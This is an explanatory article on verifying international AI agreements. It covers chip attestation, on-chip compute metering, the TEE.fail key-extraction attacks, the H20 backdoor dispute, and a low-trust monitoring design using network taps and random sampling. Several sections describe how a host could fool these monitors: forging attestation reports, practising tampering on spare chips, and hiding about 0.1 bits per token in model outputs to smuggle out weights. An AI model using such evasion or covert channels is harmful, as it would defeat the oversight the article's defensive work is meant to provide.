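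Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would have to enter many more buildings, including some unrelated to advanced AI. Baker and colleagues see monitoring as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap enough to spread. They do not expect it to keep a particular ability out of reach forever.

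## Can AI chips be trusted to report on themselves?

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, can already sign a statement about the software it is running. This is called attestation, and cloud companies offer it to customers who want proof that their data are protected. An AI agreement could use it to check what a data centre is doing without showing inspectors the host's model or training data. It works in four steps:

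1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret key into the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware that carries the maker's signature. It also calculates a hash of its software, known as a measurement.
3. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs it with the secret key. The number shows that the report is not an old one.
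4. The inspector checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor checks the H100's report, according to Ansari. A TEE is a protected area meant to keep code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. The H100 also has its own TEE.

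As with the signature on an IAEA picture, a valid signature shows only that something with the right key signed the report.

### What a report can show

| Claim | What the chip would provide | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signature from its own key | Whether someone has copied the key |
| Location | Quick replies to servers in known places | What the chip is computing |
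| Software | A measurement of its firmware and programs | Whether the approved software has a hidden flaw |
| Amount of computing | Signed totals from counters the owner cannot reset | Whether the rules allowed the work |

The location check sets an upper limit on a chip's distance from the server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Delays in cables and electronics only make the chip look further away. But the server is timing whatever holds the chip's key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the check also reveals little while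 chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Both sides have to trust the chip's maker. If the maker kept copies of the chips' secret keys, it could sign reports for software that was not running, or for chips that did not exist. It also writes the firmware, where it could hide a way to copy the host's model. Rivals are unlikely to trust the same maker, since China has reason to doubt American chips and American inspectors would have reason to doubt Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues think features inside chips could eventually give the smallest margins of error of any verification method, but they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems.

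Self-reporting by chips also has practical limits. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and Ansari reports that existing TEEs on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several, although NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would. If a signing method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the chip.

### Three ways to count the computing

Knowing which software a chip runs does not reveal how much work it has done. Ansari compares three designs for measuring this.

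The cheapest way for a chip to report on itself would be to use counters that the H100 already has. These record operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other chips. But engineers built them to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Verifying a treaty would require counters that the owner could not reset or falsify.

A second design, by the researcher Petrie, spreads thousands of small licensing circuits across the chip. Each controls a piece of logic the chip needs and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. If the allowance runs out before the circuit receives a new licence with a valid signature, the circuit stops that logic and the chip fails. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but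 they are all exposed on the chip's surface, with no common barrier around them.

The third design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor checks the instructions and data that pass through and adds up the computing done, without counting the same work twice. It sits in an enclosure that detects intrusion, wipes the secrets inside and can permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. Its designers recommend open-source circuits so that both sides can study the plans, but the two sides would still have to check whether the finished units matched the plans.

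| | Existing counters | Licensing circuits | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | Lowest, since the counters exist | Under 1 percent of the chip's area | An extra processor and enclosure, and an unknown loss of speed |
| Main weakness | The owner can reach them through firmware | No single protective barrier | One processor whose failure defeats the whole system |
| Readiness | Counters exist, but not in a tamper-resistant form | A detailed circuit design | A design that may need several years to reach high physical security |

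Ansari suggests using counters for domestic rules, where data centre operators cooperate, and enclosures for treaties. This is sensible because a host that wants to cheat could falsify the counters. But in April 2026 Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering. Scher and Thiergart had estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They may have been right about the engineering, but their estimate depended on somebody funding the work.

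Licensing also gives whoever issues the licences the power to stop the chips. Under one proposal, a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. If one government issued the licences, it could shut down another's data centres during a crisis. FlexHEG's designers propose requiring approval from all or a majority of a set group of governments. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools. If an agreement only requires measuring how much computing took place, the chips could be built without the off-switch, which would remove one of the host's strongest reasons to refuse them.

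### Stolen keys for under $1,000

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in current server processors. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes it as the latest of three new physical attacks on TEEs. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a data centre's owner has.

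Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, using second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. Earlier researchers had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. The results differed by product:

| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Intel's SGX and TDX, on fifth-generation Xeon processors | The researchers extracted an attestation key and could sign false reports |
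| AMD's SEV-SNP, on Zen 5 EPYC processors | They extracted signing keys from a program inside the protected area |
| NVIDIA's Confidential Computing | They passed off another computer's report as their own while running unprotected work |

The Intel result is the most worrying for an agreement. The machine had the latest security updates, and Intel's system rated it fully trusted. With the key they extracted from it, the researchers could produce false reports on any processor. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. They used an NVIDIA report from a different computer, and the false Intel report hid that the machines were different.

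A host could exploit the same gap by keeping a few compliant machines and passing off their reports as coming from other machines that did forbidden work. Inspectors might notice if one chip's identity appeared in two places, or if a site had more chips than reports. A stolen key would also let the host read confidential tests that an inspector ran on the host's machines, and prepare its models to pass them.

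Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they assume that whoever runs the data centre will protect it physically. Neither planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Intel told the researchers that an update could not correct the underlying weakness in existing processors. The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company it trusts, but an arms control inspector has to assume that the data centre's owner may be the attacker.

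Attackers have also compromised TEEs without physical access. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists software attacks on AMD's and Intel's TEEs in 2023 and 2024. In February 2025, Google reported that a flaw in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the lowest level of their software, allowed an attacker to load a malicious version. Makers can often correct such flaws, but under a treaty each correction would need new approval, as corrections to the IAEA's cameras do.

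Chuang and colleagues report that some users have responded by accepting only processors in known, secure locations. This would help a treaty less than it helps a cloud customer, because the host controls the building. The approach would also be circular if the proof of location depended on a key that the host could steal.

### China's questions about the H20

The host's fear led to a public dispute before any treaty required such chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip the company was selling in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

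The Chinese regulator that summoned NVIDIA over backdoor risks in its H20 chip offered little evidence. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It did not identify a flaw in the H20 or present a test that showed one.

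The lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The bill was evidence that they wanted chips to be tracked, but it didn't show that the H20 already had tracking. They would have had less need for a law if every NVIDIA chip already reported its location.

NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. This answered the accusation about remote shutdown more directly than the one about tracking, since a chip can reveal its location without letting anyone control it. NVIDIA could not have proved its denial, because nobody can yet show that a chip of this size contains no hidden function.

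Politics may also have influenced the regulator. The United States had banned H20 sales to China in April and lifted the ban about two weeks before the summons. According to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that lifting the ban was meant to keep China "addicted" to American technology. This gave the Chinese government a commercial reason, as well as a security reason, to discourage its companies from buying the chip. As with Iran's accusations about the cameras at Karaj, outsiders cannot easily separate security concerns from other motives.

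### Location checks in Congress

The regulator's claim that the tracking technology was mature looks stronger now than it did in 2025. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The product works, but it is designed for owners who want to monitor their own chips, and nothing suggests that it would withstand an owner's attempts to falsify its reports.

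In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could implement the act's tracking measures. He recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put it in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Both claims could be true, since adding a location signal to a chip is much easier than making one that a government cannot fake.

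The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose from several mechanisms, including periodic visits to the buyer's site, and would not require a signal from the chip, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert that quotes the text at length. The department would have a year to require a mechanism, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill became law. Companies would have to report evidence of tampering and any chip whose location they could not confirm. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so inspected companies could move incriminating items off the site before the auditors arrived.

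On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add three chip-export bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not yet voted on the combined bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

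The United States still allows, case by case, some sales to China of the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20. The proposed location rules cover exports to any foreign country, so if the bill passes and the H200 falls under it, Chinese companies might have to accept the kind of function their regulator objected to in 2025. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This requirement would be close to the remote control the regulator feared.

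Avellar argues that export controls are a chance to test verification methods that international agreements could later use. Engineers would learn, for example, how often chips fail a location check even when they are where they should be. But the Soviet Union helped write the rules for CargoScan and could examine the machine, while a Chinese buyer would have no comparable say over a tracker that American law required. After several years of such trackers, China might be less willing to accept a similar device under a treaty.

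### Practising on spare chips

Ansari argues that treaty hardware only has to be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's equipment, rather than tamper-proof. This is a more realistic goal, since no known enclosure can keep out a government indefinitely. But tamper evidence is harder to achieve with AI chips than with seals.

Unlike seals, which the agency owns and hands out as it chooses, AI chips belong to the host, which can ruin as many as it likes in private. A country with 500,000 chips worth $30,000 each could destroy 1,000 of them while perfecting an attack, at a cost of $30 million, or 0.2 percent of the value of all its chips. If 2 percent of the chips fail every year anyway, the 1,000 would be easy to hide among 10,000 ordinary failures. Inspectors could demand to examine every dead chip, but the host might refuse because the chips could still contain its secrets.

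TEE.fail also shows that an attacker can steal a key while the machine keeps its fully trusted rating. A seal on the chip alone might not reveal the attack, so the protection would have to cover the whole server, including the connections between its parts, and someone would have to inspect it in person.

The large number of chips helps inspectors in one respect, because it can make even a mediocre enclosure a strong deterrent. If every chip has its own key, and no key can sign for another chip, a host that wants 5,000 chips for secret work has to break into 5,000 enclosures. Suppose inspectors examine a random 1 percent of all enclosures, and each break-in has a 10 percent chance of leaving a mark they can find. They would expect to examine about 50 of the altered enclosures, and their chance of finding at least one mark would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 percent.

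That calculation assumes that each break-in independently risks leaving a mark. A host with enough spares can practise until its method leaves no mark, then repeat it 5,000 times. Inspectors would need to try to break into the enclosures without leaving a mark, with as many spares and as much skill as the host, and change the design when they succeeded. Replacing the enclosures would be expensive, but cheaper than replacing the chips if engineers had designed the two to be separable.

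How secure the chips must be therefore depends on who is trying to defeat them. Avellar considers an export check useful if it makes evasion more expensive, which is enough against many smugglers. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model will pay much more. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against such governments, but they argue that physical access for inspectors can often make up for weak technology. The host could still practise an attack elsewhere, but it would have to carry out the real one in view of inspectors or cameras in the data centre.

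## Can AI computing be monitored without a chip both sides trust?

With attestation, both sides have to trust one chip and the company that made it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, tries to avoid this. It was published in June 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on a shared chip, since in three decades nobody produced electronics for verifying warheads that both sides trusted. Each side would instead bring computers that it trusts and check the other side's results. The only parts both sides would have to trust are optical components simple enough to examine with a microscope.

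Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in the draft, and nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants a system that data centres could add to their existing AI chips within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. It would record far more than the total amount of computing, since inspectors could learn little from a total about whether a host used only approved models or helped someone commit fraud. The hardest violation to catch is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because the chips and the model are both legal.

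### One request, from question to verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. The servers that answer it belong to an isolated group of perhaps a few hundred chips. Their only outside connection passes through a network tap, a device that copies or records the traffic.

1. The question and the answer pass the tap, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap doesn't interpret any of it. It divides the traffic into blocks and calculates a hash of each one.
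2. Only the hashes leave the site. Each is a cryptographic commitment, like the hash of the punched card in the warhead proposal.
3. The host stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each part supposedly contained.
4. Some time later, the inspector picks hashes at random and sends the list into an isolated room inside the data centre.
5. The host supplies the matching traffic and whatever else the computers in the room need to repeat the work, including the model.
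6. The room has at least three computers. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks that the data match the hashes.
7. Each computer runs the model on the customer's question again, compares the answer with the recorded one, and checks whether the rules allowed the work.
8. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room and goes to both sides. When everything is in order, it could be just the list of hashes they checked.

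The customer's question never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The inspector can also reanalyze old records with better software, as Dorschel and colleagues did with old chip images.

Repeating an AI model's work takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya would therefore give each side a small, simple computer that it trusts and a fast one that it doesn't. The small computer sends the fast one the question but withholds the host's recorded answer. A sabotaged fast computer can't copy that answer, so it can match it only by doing the work. It could still cause false alarms by giving wrong answers.

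### Glass between the two sides

The inspector's tap handles the host's secrets, so the host has to be sure that only hashes come out of it. The host checks this with an optical splitter, which sends the same light signal down two fibres. The simplest kind is made of glass strands fused together, with no electronics to sabotage. The splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends, which the host compares with hashes it recalculates from its own record of the traffic. If the tap adds or changes anything, the two sets won't match.

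The inspector's list of hashes enters the room through a one-way link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. The host can add splitters to check that no light travels back.

Even correct hashes could carry a hidden message in the timing or physical properties of the light. The tap's signal therefore goes first to a device that the host controls, which reads the hashes and retransmits them with its own laser and on its own schedule. This removes anything hidden in the original light. But the host could use this device to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the retransmitted signal to the inspector's equipment for comparison.

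This addresses the problem of who has the equipment last in a different way. Both sides can watch the device's output all the time, so they don't take turns examining it in private.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a detailed design for the tap. Some network traffic has to contain random numbers for security, and whoever chose those numbers could use them to hide a message. The tap therefore replaces them with numbers that both sides generate together. For each bit, the host and the inspector each secretly choose 0 or 1, commit to the choice, and then reveal it. The result is 0 if the choices match and 1 if they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit before it sees the other's choice.

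### What 3,000 checks can show

Repeating every request would take about as much computing as the data centre itself uses, so the inspector repeats only a random sample. If a share p of the records are violations, the chance that n random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with altered chips in a batch.

If every check passes, the inspector can also estimate an upper limit on p, the violating share. Violations would escape all n checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If pn = 3, that probability is e^(−3), or about 5 percent, so the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the violating share is below about 3 ÷ n.

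| Checks, all passed | Violating share is below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | More than 99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the data centre, so a huge site needs no more checks than a small one. But a small share of a huge site's work is still a lot of computing. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 checks all pass, up to 0.1 percent of that work could still break the rules, which is 17 million requests a day or the full-time work of 200 chips. Ruling out more than 1,700 violations a day would take about 30 million checks, all of them passing.

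Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large secret project than a few dangerous requests. But if the host keeps cheating, the chance of catching it grows over time. Suppose 0.01 percent of the work breaks the rules and the inspector makes 3,000 checks a day. The chance of finding a violation is 26 percent on the first day and 95 percent within ten days.

As with the chips, these figures are weaker if checks miss violations. If a check recognises a violation only half the time, 3,000 clean checks put the upper limit on the violating share at 0.2 percent rather than 0.1 percent. The records also have to cover all the computing, because the inspector can't sample unrecorded work.

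### Computing outside the records

The clearest gap is undeclared data centres. Cankaya and colleagues exclude them from the scope of their design, so an agreement would still need chip tracking, intelligence and inspections to find hidden sites. Strict monitoring could make the problem worse by giving the host a reason to move its most sensitive work to chips the inspector doesn't know about.

At a declared site, a tap on the outside link makes it hard for the host to get the results of secret work out, though it doesn't directly stop the work. The host might try to send the results another way, such as through radio signals, power lines or sound. Cankaya thinks that blocking such paths completely is unrealistic, but that shielding, filters and deliberate noise could keep them below a thousand bits a second. At that rate, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years.

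However, a 2,000-character page would take only 16 seconds. Cankaya and colleagues recognise this risk and say inspectors would also have to measure how much computing the chips do.

The model's ordinary answers are the largest remaining leak. Models choose their words partly at random, and rerunning them doesn't reproduce their answers exactly, so inspectors can't explain some of the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, a short piece of text. At a site with 200,000 fully used chips, all producing answers under the host's control, that is about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst-case rate is 40,000 times the limit they hope to achieve for the other hidden paths.

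### When the answer doesn't repeat

Closing this leak requires the computers in the room to reproduce the original work exactly. This is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds to 100 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. An AI model does vast numbers of such sums, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

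Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. The host records the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last item changes during normal operation. With this information, Cankaya reproduced the work of several kinds of NVIDIA chip bit for bit, using software alone, so the computers in the room don't need the same chips as the host. The method fails if the host's software adds numbers in an order that depends on which part of the chip finishes first, but common programs can avoid this without slowing down.

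This is a strong answer to the claim that AI computing can't be repeated exactly. However, Cankaya demonstrated the full simulation only on a fairly small model of 4 billion parameters and has not yet made the software efficient. Somebody would also have to retest the method whenever the host changed its software or chips.

Training is harder to check than answering requests because each step depends on the ones before it, and thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. The isolated group might have to include every chip in the training run, or the inspector would have to tap the links between those chips. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the site, or at most $1 million for a $10 billion site. Internal links carry much more traffic, so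 inspectors would probably have to sample it and introduce the taps in phases. The difficulty of checking training is a serious limitation for an agreement meant mainly to restrict it.

### Fault or cheating?

An audit can fail in three ways, and they don't mean the same thing:

- If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. This is the clearest case, though a broken disk could also be responsible.
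- If the repeated work gives a different answer, the host may have lied about what it did. It may also have recorded a setting wrongly, or a stray cosmic ray may have changed a bit in a chip.
- If the three computers disagree with one another, at least one of them is faulty or compromised. No result leaves the room until the two sides have investigated.

A host can hide cheating among honest errors if it cheats rarely enough. Suppose one in 1,000 checks of honest work fails. An inspector who makes 3,000 checks a day should expect about three failures. If the host also cheats in 0.1 percent of its work, the average rises to six, but about one honest day in 12 would have at least six failures by chance. The difference becomes clear over 30 days, when the inspector should expect about 180 failures instead of 90. Chance alone would rarely move the honest total by more than 20.

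This works only if both sides know the normal failure rate. Cankaya wants tests to establish that rate before the system goes into use, but a host planning to cheat could make its equipment look less reliable during those tests. If some failures are normal, the inspector also can't use the simple rule that assumes every check passes.

Judging what people use a model for would produce more doubtful cases than checking whether the model is on an approved list. The list check only requires comparing files, while deciding whether an answer helped a fraudster takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this but says it is an open question whether they can resist manipulation. If they wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent records, 3,000 checks a day would produce 30 false accusations.

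The host also has to worry about faults, because an inspector's computer could be rigged to give different results from the others, and each mismatch could leak one bit of secret information to the inspector. Cankaya therefore wants an agreed limit on faults and a procedure in which the host reveals more at each stage until both sides know whether a fault was caused by error or cheating. The draft doesn't set out that procedure, although deterrence depends on it.

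### Three computers in a guarded room

Comparing the computers' results reveals sabotage only if the same attack doesn't work on all of them. Cankaya wants the three computers to have different chips, suppliers and software. But they also have to produce identical results, which gives engineers a reason to share code between them. A flaw in that code could make all three give the same wrong answer. The host could practise its attacks on copies of the equipment, although a real attack would have to defeat every layer of protection at once.

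The room also creates a new danger for the host, because the inspector's computer works directly on the host's models and customer data. Even a few leaked bits could matter, so the room needs stricter protection than the server halls. It could be as small as three racks, which makes it easier to protect. But a room in every data centre would mean guarding many rooms, while a single shared room would require the host to send its secrets between sites. The inspector could hardly take its computer home to examine it afterwards, for the same reason that Tolk ruled this out for detectors that had measured sensitive items.

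The system would rely heavily on people and cameras to watch who enters the data centre, what equipment visitors touch and where the taps' cables run. One unrecorded cable that bypasses a tap could make the sampling figures meaningless. To prevent this, Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members have varied backgrounds and watch one another, rather than relying on seals or secret keys alone.

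CargoScan had similar protection because Americans lived beside it. Protecting many data centres this way would take far more people. Keeping one guard post staffed around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so ten posts at each of 100 sites would require more than 4,000 guards. Cameras could reduce that number, but both sides would have to trust them.

Cankaya has not settled where to put the inspector's end of the system, how to install the taps securely or how to power them. If the hashes cross the host's territory, the host might block some of them, but the taps could sign a running summary of all the hashes so far, which would reveal the gap later.

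### Proofs instead of a room

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the room. The host would prove mathematically that a particular model had produced the recorded answer to a particular question, without showing the inspector the model or the question. The inspector's computer would only check the proof, so it would never handle the host's secrets.

The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. In the example with 17 billion daily requests, each working chip answers about 85,000 requests a day, so proving a request takes roughly 800 times as long as answering it.

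With sampling, this requires fewer chips than it might seem. Producing 3,000 proofs a day would take 28 chips. If the host set aside 100 of its 200,000 chips, they could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and a day without failed proofs would limit the violating share to 0.028 percent. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, so the same 100 chips would give a limit of 0.28 percent. That estimate extends a trend far beyond the models researchers have tested.

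Another problem is that these proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the result may differ slightly from the host's recorded answer. Simulating the chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still an open research problem. Most current systems also require the host to publish the model's architecture, which a company may consider a trade secret. And a proof that the host ran the approved model doesn't show that the host ran nothing else, so the inspector would still need the taps.

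Researchers are also looking for faster methods. Anchuri's *Verifiable AI* describes one that replaces full proofs with commitments and random checks. This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the inspector gets a statistical assurance instead of a complete proof.

### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts already exist. Cankaya notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, but that operator wants an accurate record. Nobody has yet built the treaty version of the tap, with a fixed circuit that removes hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built related devices that handle such speeds, and the team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months'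 work by a small group of engineers.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has tested a way to show that a computer's memory contains no hidden data. As its *Memory Wipes* explains, the host fills the memory with data that the inspector can predict. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations, which the host has to send within a strict time limit. If the host has kept other data in the memory, it must recalculate the missing data, which takes too long.

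In a first test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the engineers overwrote an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory. They then measured the method's speed on NVIDIA's H200 chips and used the results to estimate that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. These figures replaced earlier ones that had left out part of a security requirement, which made the method look faster than it could safely be.

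The engineers hope to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped, which is far too little for a leading AI model but enough for a small one or a stolen key. Amodo has yet to find a way to wipe the network switches, which have their own memory.

A simpler approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate. Training needs much faster links than answering requests, so a low enough limit could prevent large training runs while still letting customers use the models. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, another MIRI publication, reports experiments that support this distinction and notes that Amodo has built a prototype limiter. The limiter would not show what customers did with the models, but it would need far less data from the host.

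Companies also have commercial reasons to develop some of this technology. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of verification researchers, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and useful to businesses. Customers could confirm they were using the same model outside experts had tested. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that signs a model's answers so that others can trace each answer to the model that produced it.

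Few of these devices have faced a determined attacker. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes that the company build the equipment and a government-funded institute attack it without showing the company its test plan. They would publish the failures as well as the successes. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent, but an error of that size could still hide a large project at the biggest sites.
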